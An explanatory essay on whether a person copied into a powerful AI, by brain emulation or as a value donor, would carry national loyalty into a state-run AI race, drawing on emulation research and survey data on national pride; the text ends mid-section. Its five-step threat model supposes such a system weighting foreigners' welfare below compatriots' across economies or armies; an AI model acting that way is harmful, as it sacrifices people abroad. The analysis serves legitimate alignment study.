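# National loyalty of a human template in a geopolitical AI race

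## What a human template is and why its nationality matters

A human template is a person whose mind or values engineers copy into a powerful AI system. The idea comes from work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Philosophers have tried for a very long time to write down human values, but nobody has succeeded, and any list short enough to program leaves out things that almost everyone cares about. Copying a person is meant to avoid the need for a list, because a living person already has the values and the judgement to apply them to cases nobody foresaw.

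In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) survey what neuroscience could do for safe AI. They point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and that they cope with situations far from their past experience. But a straight copy of a human brain would also reproduce human faults, such as favoring people who are close by family, politics, gender or race. The list leaves out country, though it plainly could include it. Their example of an exemplary mind to copy is Gandhi, who spent decades leading India's movement for independence, so even someone chosen for their good character can have a strong national loyalty. Mineault and colleagues instead recommend identifying useful properties of brains, such as robust perception, and reproducing those without copying any one person.

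Anyone who copies one person also copies that person's nationality. Most people show some national partiality, which means giving the interests of their own country or compatriots more weight than equal interests of foreigners. We can measure its strength with the partiality weight, w, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that a person gives a foreigner's welfare when a compatriot's counts as 1. Someone with w = 1 is impartial between nations, someone with w = 0.5 would accept up to two units of harm abroad for one unit of benefit at home, and someone with w = 0 gives foreigners no weight at all. This is a simplification, since a person's w surely varies with the foreigners and the stakes, but it lets us ask what a given degree of loyalty would do. Patriotism, which is love of one's country or allegiance to it, is compatible with a w close to 1, but nationalism, which is devotion that places one's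 own country above all others, hardly is.

### Two ways to copy a person

The more literal route is whole brain emulation, in which software reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. The running copy is called an emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the procedure as scanning a brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware.

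The other kind of template is a value donor, a person whose values, but not whole mind, become the goal of an AI system. Engineers would have to infer those values from what the donor has written, said and chosen, or perhaps from recordings of brain activity, and then train a system to act on them. In a more ambitious variant, the goal would be the donor's idealised values, the ones the donor would hold after learning more and reflecting longer.

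The two routes differ in how much they copy and in whether they reproduce the original's internal workings. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation mathematically. Suppose a system has an internal state $x$ that changes by a rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system simulates the original if, starting from a nearly matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if its internal rule is also $f$, apart from a possible relabelling of the states.

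*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

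A value donor falls on the simulation side of that line, though this inference is not from Zanichelli and colleagues, who do not discuss value donors. The system would get the opinions the donor expressed, plus a guess about everything else, including how the donor would treat a foreign country in an unprecedented crisis.

### The worry in five steps

In a geopolitical AI race, rival governments compete to build advanced AI first. This competition could make a template's nationality a danger rather than just a biographical detail, through the following steps.

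1. A government picks one of its own citizens. This presupposes a state-led project, meaning an AI project that a government directs, or funds and staffs. A private company might choose differently, and a project might use many people or no template at all.
2. The citizen favours their country. Surveys can ask about this, and experiments can measure national parochialism, the tendency to cooperate more with people of one's own nation than with foreigners. But people vary, and the person chosen could be one of those with a w near 1.
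3. Copying keeps the preference. A crude copy might lose it. So might a good one, through value drift: change in a copy's values after copying, whether from experience, reflection or technical error.
4. Power magnifies it. A voter with w = 0.8 does foreigners little harm. A system that runs an economy or an army would apply the same weight to millions of people at once. If the system only advises, or if it makes everyone so rich that favouritism costs foreigners almost nothing, the magnification never comes.
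5. Rivals foresee all this and act on it, by racing harder, stealing the technology, sabotaging the project or bargaining. They might also have done those things anyway. A government that fears a foreign superintelligence may not much care whose mind went into it.

Some parts of this chain come from work on emulation, but the works discussed in this section do not connect them to nationality, so the chain as a whole is a reconstruction.

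A long chain of steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent is only an illustration, and the multiplication understates the danger in one respect, because rivals respond to what they believe. Even if copying erased national loyalty, a rival government that could not verify this would have the same reason to race or strike as if the loyalty had survived. The harm to foreigners does not depend on any reaction from rivals.

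### From Hanson's uploads to the question of whom to copy

The idea that it could matter a great deal which people are copied first goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson imagined that scientists would learn to model small units of the brain, such as cells and synapses, before they learned to write intelligent software from scratch. They could then "port" a human mind to a computer, as a programmer moves software to a new machine without understanding all of it. Hanson called the result an upload.

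Most of Hanson's essay is about economics. An upload can copy itself, and the copy needs no childhood or training. If an uploaded contract lawyer would be content to exist on a modest wage, lenders would pay for more and more copies of her until wages for contract lawyers fell to the lowest level that any such upload accepts. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the same woman. Hanson thought that if making a first upload is expensive and copying it is cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might fill almost every kind of job. He also expected values to pass from an upload to its copies far more reliably than from parents to children.

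The worry about nationality grew out of those two claims, which together imply that most of the workforce would closely reproduce the values of a few dozen people. In Hanson's essay, however, investors choose whom to upload, and they look for people able and willing to work hard for little pay. He suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, because legal permission to dissect their brains could be easier to get. States appear mainly as regulators that might tax or ban uploads. He argued that without a world government a ban would only cause delay, since somebody would eventually develop uploads "in some country". He saw no clear military implications beyond the general risks of rapid change.

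Replacing the investor with a government changes what the selection favours. A lender wants repayment, while a ministry of defence presumably wants reliability, by which it largely means loyalty to the state.

Hanson's essay also gives reason to think that a template's national loyalty might change in its copies. He expected uploads' values to evolve quickly, partly because lenders would favour people with pliable values and partly because a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest. This could weaken national loyalty, or strengthen it if funding went to loyal copies.

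The 2008 roadmap turned the thought experiment into an engineering problem. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended, and the participants deliberately set aside ethics, personal identity and effects on society. The roadmap's ranking of levels of success is relevant here. The lowest levels are a parts list and a complete scan. A higher level is a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of normal human behaviour and can learn, but does not reproduce a particular person. Above that is the individual brain emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of one specific person. The highest levels are harder to test and include being conscious in the way the original was.

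Presumably only an emulation of a particular person would have a nationality from the start, since a generic human mind would have no country until somebody raised it in one. Emulating a particular person may also require a more detailed model. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought the necessary level of detail was somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside cells. Some thought that capturing what is particular to one brain would require modeling at least the electrical properties of cell membranes.

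Later writers addressed topics the workshop had left out. Carl Shulman wrote about the power that groups of emulations could have, and Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy asked directly whom to upload first.

### How far brain emulation has come

No one has emulated a human being or a mouse. Sceptics often point to the roundworm *C. elegans*. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) relays their complaint that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, yet there is still no convincing digital worm.

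Emulation needs recordings of brain activity, a map of the brain's wiring, and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues found large gains in all three since 2008. The cost of mapping fell from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded every neuron of any animal at the speed at which neurons fire, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include. The report does not address whether an emulation would preserve personality, which a national template depends on. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

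The companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a sense of the distance left to cover:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped at the level of single connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ | whole nervous system, about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | female brain; male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
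| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex |

The largest whole-brain map so far covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing part of the tracing. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, so machines would have to do far more of the work.

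In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that moves. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company hopes to emulate a mouse within two years and, in the long run, a human. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system than the headline suggests. Its model of the fly's brain has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the model. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and uses their activity to set turning, speed, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

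The simulated fly finds food, stops to clean itself and eats. But the team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body, and the visual input hardly affects behaviour yet. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are "largely missing". Eon Systems cautions that the demonstration does not prove wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

The lack of learning is a serious gap for a human template. People learn their attachment to a country such as Norway or Brazil. A model with fixed connections might preserve that attachment as it was at one moment, if the connections store it. But the model could not retain new information for long, so it could not respond to a new war or alliance as the original person would.

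*Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Max Schons, who helped write the 2025 report, describes the one much-cited simulation at human scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fraction of its real connections. The simulation therefore had as many neurons as a human brain but reproduced nothing recognisable of the man who was scanned.

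The cost of a real human template has to be estimated mostly from figures for smaller animals, which have been falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough, thanks to a technique that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and AI that corrects tracing errors. Scaling his mouse figure up by brain volume gives roughly $220–360 billion for one human. Another fall in cost as large as the one between the two mouse estimates would bring that down to $1–5 billion, which a rich state could easily afford. These human figures are rough. They cover only the wiring map and assume that methods proven on a mouse would work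 on a brain thousands of times larger.

Running the emulation would cost still more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1–3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion operations a second. The memory alone would require 12,500 to 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Estimates of when a human brain will first be emulated are even less certain. Schons thinks it plausible that people now alive will see it happen, though he expects it to take decades. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2064. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could be emulated within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars.

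### Why trained AI is likely to come first

Hanson's scenario depended on intelligent software being harder to write than brains are to copy. So far the software has proved easier, because companies could train it on data instead of writing it by hand. Trained systems are already in use, while brain emulation has got no further than the fly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, concludes that human emulations may never exist, and that if they do, they will probably arrive in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), or both. One respondent recalled big projects that had missed their goals, including part of the European Union's Human Brain Project. Trained AI could speed up emulation by taking over the tracing and modelling, but it would still have come first.

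An emulation that arrives after purpose-built AI might have little left to do. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with such AI at cognitive work and are not obviously more trustworthy. Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but says he is now less certain of that hope, given how quickly AI has advanced.

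Emulation could still matter a good deal in a future where AI development is paused. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which trained AI causes a string of catastrophes in the late 2030s, a pause follows, and researchers later turn to emulation as the most promising way forward. The essay on the AI transition likewise places most of the value of emulation in a world with a global moratorium on AI development. Neither work discusses nationality. But governments would have to enforce such a pause, so they would probably also control whatever came next, and the worry about nationality begins with a government choosing the template.

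The value-donor route does not have to wait for any of this, because it starts from a trained AI system and a record of one person, and both exist today. Mineault and colleagues also discuss methods between the two routes, such as tuning an AI system on brain recordings or inferring what a brain finds rewarding, and neither requires a complete scan.

The most plausible reason to use a single donor is control. If the aim is only to teach a system human values in general, the essay on the AI transition makes a fair point that living people and language models can supply them with fewer resources than an emulation could, and that approach gives no reason to choose one person over the rest. But a system based on an average of millions of people would not be subordinate to anyone. A government that wanted a system with known and predictable commitments might well prefer to use an official whose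 record it had been reading for thirty years.

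## How surveys measure attachment to one's country

For decades, social scientists have asked people in surveys how they feel about their country. The answers give a first idea of how common strong national loyalty is and who tends to have it. They are less useful for estimating the partiality weight w, because the questions rarely require people to weigh a benefit to compatriots against a harm to foreigners.

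The best source for comparing countries is the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of national research teams that ask samples of their own populations the same questions. Its surveys covered national identity in 1995, 2003, 2013 and 2023. According to the ISSP, the 2023 data file covers 29 countries, including the United States, Russia, India, France, Germany and Taiwan, but not China. GESIS's *ISSP 2023* explains that the data archive replaced a preliminary release planned for late 2025 with a single release in early 2026. Researchers have therefore had less than a year to publish comparisons, and the clearest 2023 figures come from national teams that reported their own results early.

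### Loyalty to a country in the wrong

Two of the module's questions come close to the worry about a loyal template. Respondents to the master questionnaire, ISSP's *2023 National Identity and Citizenship* (2022), rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that "People should support their country even if the country is in the wrong." A later question concerns the statement that their country "should follow its own interests, even if this leads to conflicts with other nations." The first question is about loyalty that overrides a person's own moral judgement. Someone can agree with the second statement without thinking that their country is doing anything wrong, and the conflict could be anything from a quarrel over fishing quotas to a war.

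Canadians answered the two questions very differently. Wilkins-Laflamme (2024), in *National Identity and Citizenship 2023*, reports that 11.8 percent agreed with supporting a country in the wrong and 69.3 percent disagreed, about half of them strongly. But 49.6 percent agreed that Canada should follow its own interests even at the price of conflict. It follows that at least 38 percent of Canadians accept conflict for the sake of national interest without accepting a duty to back their country when it is wrong. Someone from this group would make a loyal template with limits, and much would depend on how readily that person came to see the country as being in the wrong. (The survey reached 2,127 people online. Only about 5 percent of those invited took part, so the decimals deserve little trust even after weighting to match the census.)

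British opinion is similar and has been moving away from unconditional support. Curtice and Scholes (2024), in *British Social Attitudes 41*, found that agreement with the "in the wrong" statement fell from 23 percent in 1995 to 14 percent in 2023. In Ireland, 20 percent agreed in 2003, according to ARK's *ISSP Ireland* archive.

Results from Russia look very different. *Three Quarters of Russians Now Believe that ‘Russia is Better than Other Countries’* (Goble, 2025) reports that when the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling agency, asked a nearly identical question, 73 percent said that people must support their country even if it is wrong. The share who thought Russia better than other countries rose from 36 percent in 1996 to 49 percent in 2012, 64 percent in 2014 and 76 percent in 2025.

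| Country and year | Support one's country even if it is wrong | Own country is better than most others |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1995 | 23% | 52% |
| Britain, 2003 | 19% | 46% |
| Britain, 2013 | 19% | 54% |
| Britain, 2023 | 14% | 42% |
| Canada, 2023 | 12% | 70% |
| Russia, 2025 (Levada) | 73% | 76% |

Seven in ten Canadians think their country is better than most, nearly as many as in Russia, yet few would support it even if it were in the wrong. Thinking highly of a country and being willing to follow it into wrongdoing are separate attitudes, and only the second is frightening in a template. An essay in The Moscow Times (2022) similarly treats agreement with the "in the wrong" and "own interests" statements as a sign of "blind and militant" patriotism, which it contrasts with more benign kinds.

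National averages also matter less here than they would in predicting an election, because a project might need only one person. About one British adult in seven agrees with the "in the wrong" statement, so a British ministry that wanted such a person could find one. More than a quarter of Russians do not agree with it, so a Russian project could find someone who doesn't. The averages do affect whom a project is likely to get if it chooses carelessly, and perhaps also what the people choosing regard as normal.

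### Two kinds of national pride

Most published comparisons combine several questions into a scale. Smith and Kim (2005), in *National Pride in Comparative Perspective*, built two such scales from the ISSP modules of 1995–96 and 2003–04.

The general pride scale adds up answers to five statements. Three are about preferring one's country or thinking it superior: that one would rather be a citizen of it than of any other, that it is better than most, and that the world would be a better place if other people were more like one's compatriots. The fourth is that people should support their country even if it is in the wrong. The fifth, that some things about the country today make one ashamed of it, is scored in reverse. Each answer earns 1 to 5 points, so totals run from 5 to 25, and someone who neither agrees nor disagrees with any of the statements gets 15.

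Smith and Kim asked people how proud they were of ten things, including their country's history, democracy, armed forces, science and sport. A person's score on the domain-specific scale is the number of things they were "very proud" of.

These are some of the scores for 2003–04. They are history by now, but they show how the two scales behave.

| Country | General pride (5–25) | Domains very proud of (0–10) |
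|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| United States | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| Canada | 17.0 | 2.4 |
| Russia | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Israel | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| South Korea | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| Taiwan | 15.6 | 0.9 |
| Ireland | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Great Britain | 15.1 | 2.2 |
| France | 14.4 | 1.5 |
| Sweden | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| Latvia | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Average of all countries | 15.9 | 1.8 |

Russians scored higher than the Irish on general national pride but were very proud of fewer than half as many things about their country. They ranked Russia above other countries without being much impressed by its democracy, economy or welfare system, while the Irish admired a good deal about Ireland but were less inclined to think it superior. Smith and Kim attribute the difference to the content of the questions. The general scale has what they call a "harder edge" because most of its items involve ranking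 one's country against others or putting allegiance before moral judgement, whereas a person can be very proud of their country's novelists without thinking less of anyone else's.

General and domain-specific national pride correlate only weakly among individuals, at 0.34 in 2003–04, so either scale accounts for about a ninth of the variation in the other. People high in general pride tended to oppose international cooperation, take a stricter view of who counts as a true member of the nation, and think worse of immigrants. Most of these links were weak or absent for domain-specific pride. General pride is therefore the better warning sign when assessing a human template's national loyalty.

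The general score combines different attitudes. The Canadian report gives enough detail to recalculate the score for 2023, which is about 15.7, down from 17.0 twenty years earlier, though the 2023 survey ran online, which may account for some of the fall. The five statements contribute very unequally. On the 1-to-5 scale, Canadians average 3.9 for preferring Canadian citizenship and 3.9 for thinking Canada better than most countries, but only 2.1 for supporting their country when it is wrong. A country whose people were less self-satisfied but more obedient could have the same total, and it would be a more worrying source of templates.

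History explains much of the ranking. Former settler colonies such as the United States, Australia and Canada ranked near the top, above their former colonisers. Formerly socialist countries mostly ranked in the lower half. Smith and Kim attribute Germany's low scores to guilt about the Second World War, and Sweden's to a habit of associating national pride with extremism. But the differences between countries are modest. The highest and lowest countries are five points apart on a scale that spans twenty, and every country's average is within three and a half points of the score for complete indifference.

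The 2023 module kept all five general statements but only six of the ten domains, dropping the armed forces and science among others. Researchers can therefore extend the general scale to 2023, but not the original domain-specific scale.

### What age, education and majority status predict

A template would presumably be well educated, whether the project wanted a scientist, an official or a military officer, and education is one of the strongest predictors of general pride that Smith and Kim found. In every country they studied, people who had not finished secondary school had the most general pride, and university graduates almost always had the least. Older people have less schooling on average, which accounts for some of this, but after Smith and Kim allowed for age, the gap persisted in 31 countries, all but the Czech Republic and Latvia. Smith and Kim think education makes people more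 cosmopolitan.

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and survey researchers have often found this tendency to be stronger among people with less schooling. Agreeing raises the score on four of the five general statements, so the question format could explain part of the education gap.

This finding is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a highly educated template would have less general pride than the average compatriot. But other likely features of a template predict more pride, such as age, since senior people are rarely young. General pride varied with age in all the countries, and in most of them it was highest among people over 70. Smith and Kim attribute this more to generation than to ageing, because their oldest respondents were born by 1934 and grew up in a more nationalist time. If they are right, a sixty-year-old chosen today would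 not have the attitudes of a sixty-year-old in 2003.

The dominant cultural group also tends to have more general national pride than minorities. The difference was statistically significant in 13 countries, and in 12 more it pointed the same way but was not significant. The Māori in New Zealand and Muslims in the Philippines were among the exceptions. A government that prefers candidates from the majority, for whatever reason, would probably get candidates with slightly more national pride. Sex made little difference, but where there was a gap, men were nearly always prouder.

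Education had no such consistent effect on domain-specific pride. In the United States, Switzerland, Hungary and Bulgaria, graduates were the proudest. An American physicist might therefore be unusually proud of American science and democracy but less inclined than most Americans to think the country superior in general. That combination would be fairly benign, but the same physicist might also strongly want to keep American science ahead.

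These findings are averages over thousands of people. If a government picks a template because the person is loyal, that selection could easily outweigh the effect of a degree. A project that made loyalty its lowest priority might end up with a graduate as cosmopolitan as the averages predict.

### Pride that moves with events and governments

The United States has by far the most extensive recent polling, which shows how quickly pride can change. In June 2026, Gallup's *American Pride Falls to 25-Year Record Low* reported that 33 percent of American adults were "extremely proud" to be American and another 20 percent were "very proud". The "extremely proud" share was 55 percent in early 2001, rose to between 65 and 70 percent after the September 11 attacks, and stayed there until 2004. An AP-NORC poll reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that pride in the country's history,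 democracy, military and world influence had fallen since 2017.

Americans' national pride now differs much more by party than by education. Gallup found that 70 percent of Republicans were extremely proud to be American, compared with 14 percent of Democrats. Among people without a degree, the figure was 35 percent, only two points above the national figure, so graduates cannot be very far below it. Pride still differs greatly by age as well. Among people aged 55 and over, 48 percent were extremely proud, compared with 14 percent of those under 35.

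The gap between the parties is mostly new. *The Changing Landscape of American Pride and Patriotism* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth, 2026) combines 23 series of survey questions into one index from 0 to 100. Democrats and Republicans both usually scored between 80 and 90 in the 1980s and 1990s, but by 2026 Democrats were at 53 and Republicans at 89. The underlying data include two of the ISSP statements. Between 1996 and 2024, agreement that America is better than most other countries fell from 79 to 52 percent among Democrats and from 87 to 78 percent among Republicans. The share who would rather be American than a citizen of anywhere else fell from 88 to 60 percent among Democrats and from 92 to 91 percent among Republicans. Goldberg and colleagues think the country cannot survive such a decline. That conclusion goes well beyond their data, but the figures come from established polls and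 do not depend on it.

Of the index's parts, people's descriptions of themselves as patriotic had fallen least. Democrats in 2026 scored 63 for general pride but 72 for patriotism. Pride seems to be partly a judgment of how the country is doing, and people can lose it while keeping their allegiance. An American official embarrassed by the state of the country might be no less devoted to its interests.

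Pride also depends on who is in power. Republican scores on the index dropped during Joe Biden's presidency and recovered in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in Hungary under Viktor Orbán when it asked 33,486 people in 25 countries what made them proud of their country. A third of the Hungarians who identified with Orbán's coalition named the country's leadership, compared with 3 percent of other Hungarians. *Alternate Reality* (Volkov and Kolesnikov, 2023) argues that many Russians equate their country with the regime and think it their duty to support what the state does.

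A person who appears devoted to the country may be devoted mainly to the people governing it. In ordinary politics the difference shows up at the next change of government. It could matter for much longer with an emulation, since a running copy might outlast the government that commissioned it. If the template was loyal to that government, the copy could turn against the next one, while a copy of someone loyal to the country might serve both.

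Wars and threats also change opinion. According to an article from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, Levada's long-run data show that Vladimir Putin's wars have consistently raised Russians' pride in their country. The article also describes experiments that the political scientists Krishnarajan and Tolstrup ran just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A single vague message about a security threat from a neighbouring country significantly increased Russian respondents' support for war.

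An emulation's initial national pride would therefore depend partly on when the person was scanned. If a typical American had been scanned in early 2002, the emulation would have started with more national pride than the same person had in 2000 or would have had in 2015. A government in a tense race would be choosing and copying its template at a time when national feeling is usually strong. It is unclear whether the copy's pride would later fade, as most Americans' did.

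Pew's open-ended answers show what people are proud of, which scales of pride miss. The most common answer among Germans was their political system (36 percent), among Greeks their history (37 percent), and among Italians their arts and culture (38 percent). In Israel 13 percent mentioned the military, one of the highest shares in the survey. Because people answered in their own words, and many topics occurred to only a few of them, these percentages cannot rank countries by strength of feeling. But they suggest that equally proud templates might protect different things. Someone proud of their country's constitution would have more reason to refuse an order that breaches it than someone proud chiefly of the nation's power.

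### Willingness to fight

Surveys also ask what people would do for their country. The World Values Survey, which has covered many countries since the 1980s, asks whether people would be willing to fight in a war for theirs. In the 2005 Finnish data, respondents could answer only yes or no, and 966 of 1,014 gave one of those answers (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2005, Wave 5*, 2021). This format doesn't let them specify what kind of war they would fight in.

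That omission is serious here because willingness to fight measures readiness to sacrifice oneself, whereas the worry about a powerful template is mainly about its readiness to sacrifice foreigners. Finland has a long border with Russia, so a Finn who says yes is probably imagining an invasion. Someone with a partiality weight of 1, who cares equally about Finns and Russians, could still be willing to resist an unprovoked attack, and someone with a weight near 0, who cares very little about Russians, could say no out of fear.

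The ISSP asks a milder version of this question, about how important it is for a good citizen to be willing to serve in the military at a time of need. Canadians rated this 4.5 out of 7 on average, well below obeying the law and never evading taxes, which both averaged 6.2.

### China and the problem of guarded answers

China is the most important country missing from the ISSP comparison because it is the United States' main rival in AI. The 2023 module therefore cannot show whether a typical Chinese candidate would be more or less attached to their country than a typical American one. Taiwan and South Korea scored close to the international average for general pride in 2003–04, but they are poor substitutes for China. Both are democracies with quite different histories from China's, and China claims Taiwan as its territory.

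Figures for China would share a problem with the Russian ones. Where criticizing the state can be risky, some people will give an interviewer the patriotic answer whatever they think. Others may have no firm opinion and repeat what they heard on television.

If one in three of the Russians who endorsed supporting their country when it is in the wrong did so only out of caution, the true share would be about 49 percent, still more than three times the British share. Four in five of those Russians would have to be concealing their views for the true share to match the British one. That much concealment seems unlikely, so some real difference probably remains, though its exact size is uncertain.

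Researchers can use a list experiment when people might be guarded in their answers. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If the harmless list averages 2.0 and the longer one 2.5, about half the sample agrees with it. The method protects individuals because it doesn't reveal which statements each person agrees with, but for the same reason it can't be used to vet a particular candidate.

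People can also guard their answers for reasons other than fear. In a democracy with strong norms against nationalism, such as Sweden, some may understate their attachment because it sounds bad. This bias would run opposite to the one in Russia, so comparing the two countries would exaggerate the difference between them.

### What the answers measure

Researchers disagree about what these questions measure, even when respondents answer frankly. Mader and Mußotter (2025), in *Can Social Identity Theory Address the Measurement Tangle in Survey-Based National Identity Research?*, note that different studies have used the same question, "How proud are you of being [nationality]?", to measure nationalism, patriotism and national pride. One study could therefore find that nationalists are hostile to immigrants, and another that patriots are friendly to them, when both groups gave the same answer.

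Mader and Mußotter tried to sort the ISSP questions using social identity theory, a leading psychological account of how people relate to groups. They separate identification (how strongly a person feels part of the nation) from content (what the person thinks the nation is and how its members should behave). Identification has three parts: knowing that one belongs, feeling attached, and thinking well of the group. They then judged from the wording of each question what it measures.

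Statements that one's country is better than others were classified as thinking well of the group. The "in the wrong" statement was classified as content, because it expresses a norm about what citizens owe their country. If that is right, the 14 percent of Britons who agree with it may not be the ones who feel most British. A person could be intensely attached to Britain and still believe that a good citizen stops the country from doing wrong. Psychologists call this constructive patriotism, as opposed to blind patriotism, which rejects criticism of the nation as disloyal.

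The sorting rests on two researchers' reading of the questions, as they acknowledge, and others might sort them differently. The researchers did not interview respondents to learn what they meant. But their reading of the "in the wrong" statement is hard to dispute, since the statement begins "People should". The sorting also helps identify which attitudes in a template to worry about. Strong attachment with a constructive norm might be tolerable, and might even lead an emulation to restrain its own government. Weak attachment with a norm of obedience could still produce an emulation that does what the state wants.

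American polls suggest that views on whether patriotism means unconditional support are not very stable. In an earlier YouGov poll, 36 percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats said that "supporting your country unconditionally" was closer to their idea of patriotism than acknowledging its problems and seeking solutions. By June 2026, according to YouGov, the shares were half of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats. Because the two parties moved in opposite directions, the answers look more like reactions to the government of the day than settled views about what citizens owe their country.

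Who counts as a compatriot is also ambiguous. In a survey from spring 2023, Pew Research Center (2024) found that people in many countries agree that speaking the language is important for truly belonging to the nation, but are more divided about birthplace and religion. In Britain, Curtice and Scholes found that 55 percent thought it important to have been born in the country, down from 74 percent ten years before. The Canadian figure was 35 percent. A template with a narrow idea of the nation might give full weight to only some of its country's citizens, and its partiality would then endanger people at home as well as abroad.

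### From pride to the partiality weight

Because w sets how much harm abroad a person will accept for a given benefit at home, measuring it requires varying the ratio of harm to benefit until the person's answer changes. None of the questions above does this. The "own interests" question specifies neither the harm nor the benefit. One Canadian who agrees with it may be thinking of a tariff that costs Americans slightly more than it earns Canadians, while another may be thinking of something much worse. The "in the wrong" question does not even specify that foreigners are the victims, since a country can also wrong its own citizens.

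Pride in one's country is an even less direct measure of whether someone favours their compatriots. A woman who is ashamed of her country's politics may still want its citizens to get a scarce vaccine first. A man may fly the flag every day because he thinks his country is unusually generous to foreigners, and want it to stay that way.

A few questions in the Canadian survey come closer to posing a trade-off, and the answers are mixed. About 52 percent agreed that it is fair for wealthy countries to share their money with poor ones, but 46 percent wanted their government to spend less on international aid. Some of that 46 percent may have thought that aid money gets wasted, which isn't evidence about w. Only 25 percent thought that people born in Canada should have preference over immigrants in jobs, housing or health care, and 56 percent disagreed, but this question was about immigrants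 who already live in Canada.

The ISSP questionnaire asks how important it is for a good citizen to help people in their own country who are worse off, and Canadians rated this 5.9 out of 7. The core module has no matching question about people in the rest of the world. Comparing answers to the two questions would show whether respondents put compatriots first, but not how much more weight they give a compatriot's welfare than a foreigner's. Measuring that requires people to give something up, as in experiments where they divide real money between compatriots and foreigners.

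## How people treat foreigners when something is at stake

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners. In December 2018, 18,411 people in 42 nations played a short online game in which helping another player meant giving up some of their own money.

The game was a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Each player starts with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average wage in their country, and decides how many to give to a partner, who faces the same choice. The experimenters double every gift. A player who gives $g$ units and receives a gift of $h$ units therefore ends up with $10 - g + 2h$. The most extreme choices lead to these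 payoffs:

| | Partner gives 10 | Partner gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **You give 10** | 20 each | you 0, partner 30 |
| **You give 0** | you 30, partner 0 | 10 each |

Each participant made 12 decisions, every time with a new partner and without learning what earlier partners had done. Four partners were compatriots, four were foreigners from a pool of 16 nations, and four had no stated nationality. For half of the decisions, participants knew that the researchers would publish their choice on a website under a pseudonym. The other half stayed private.

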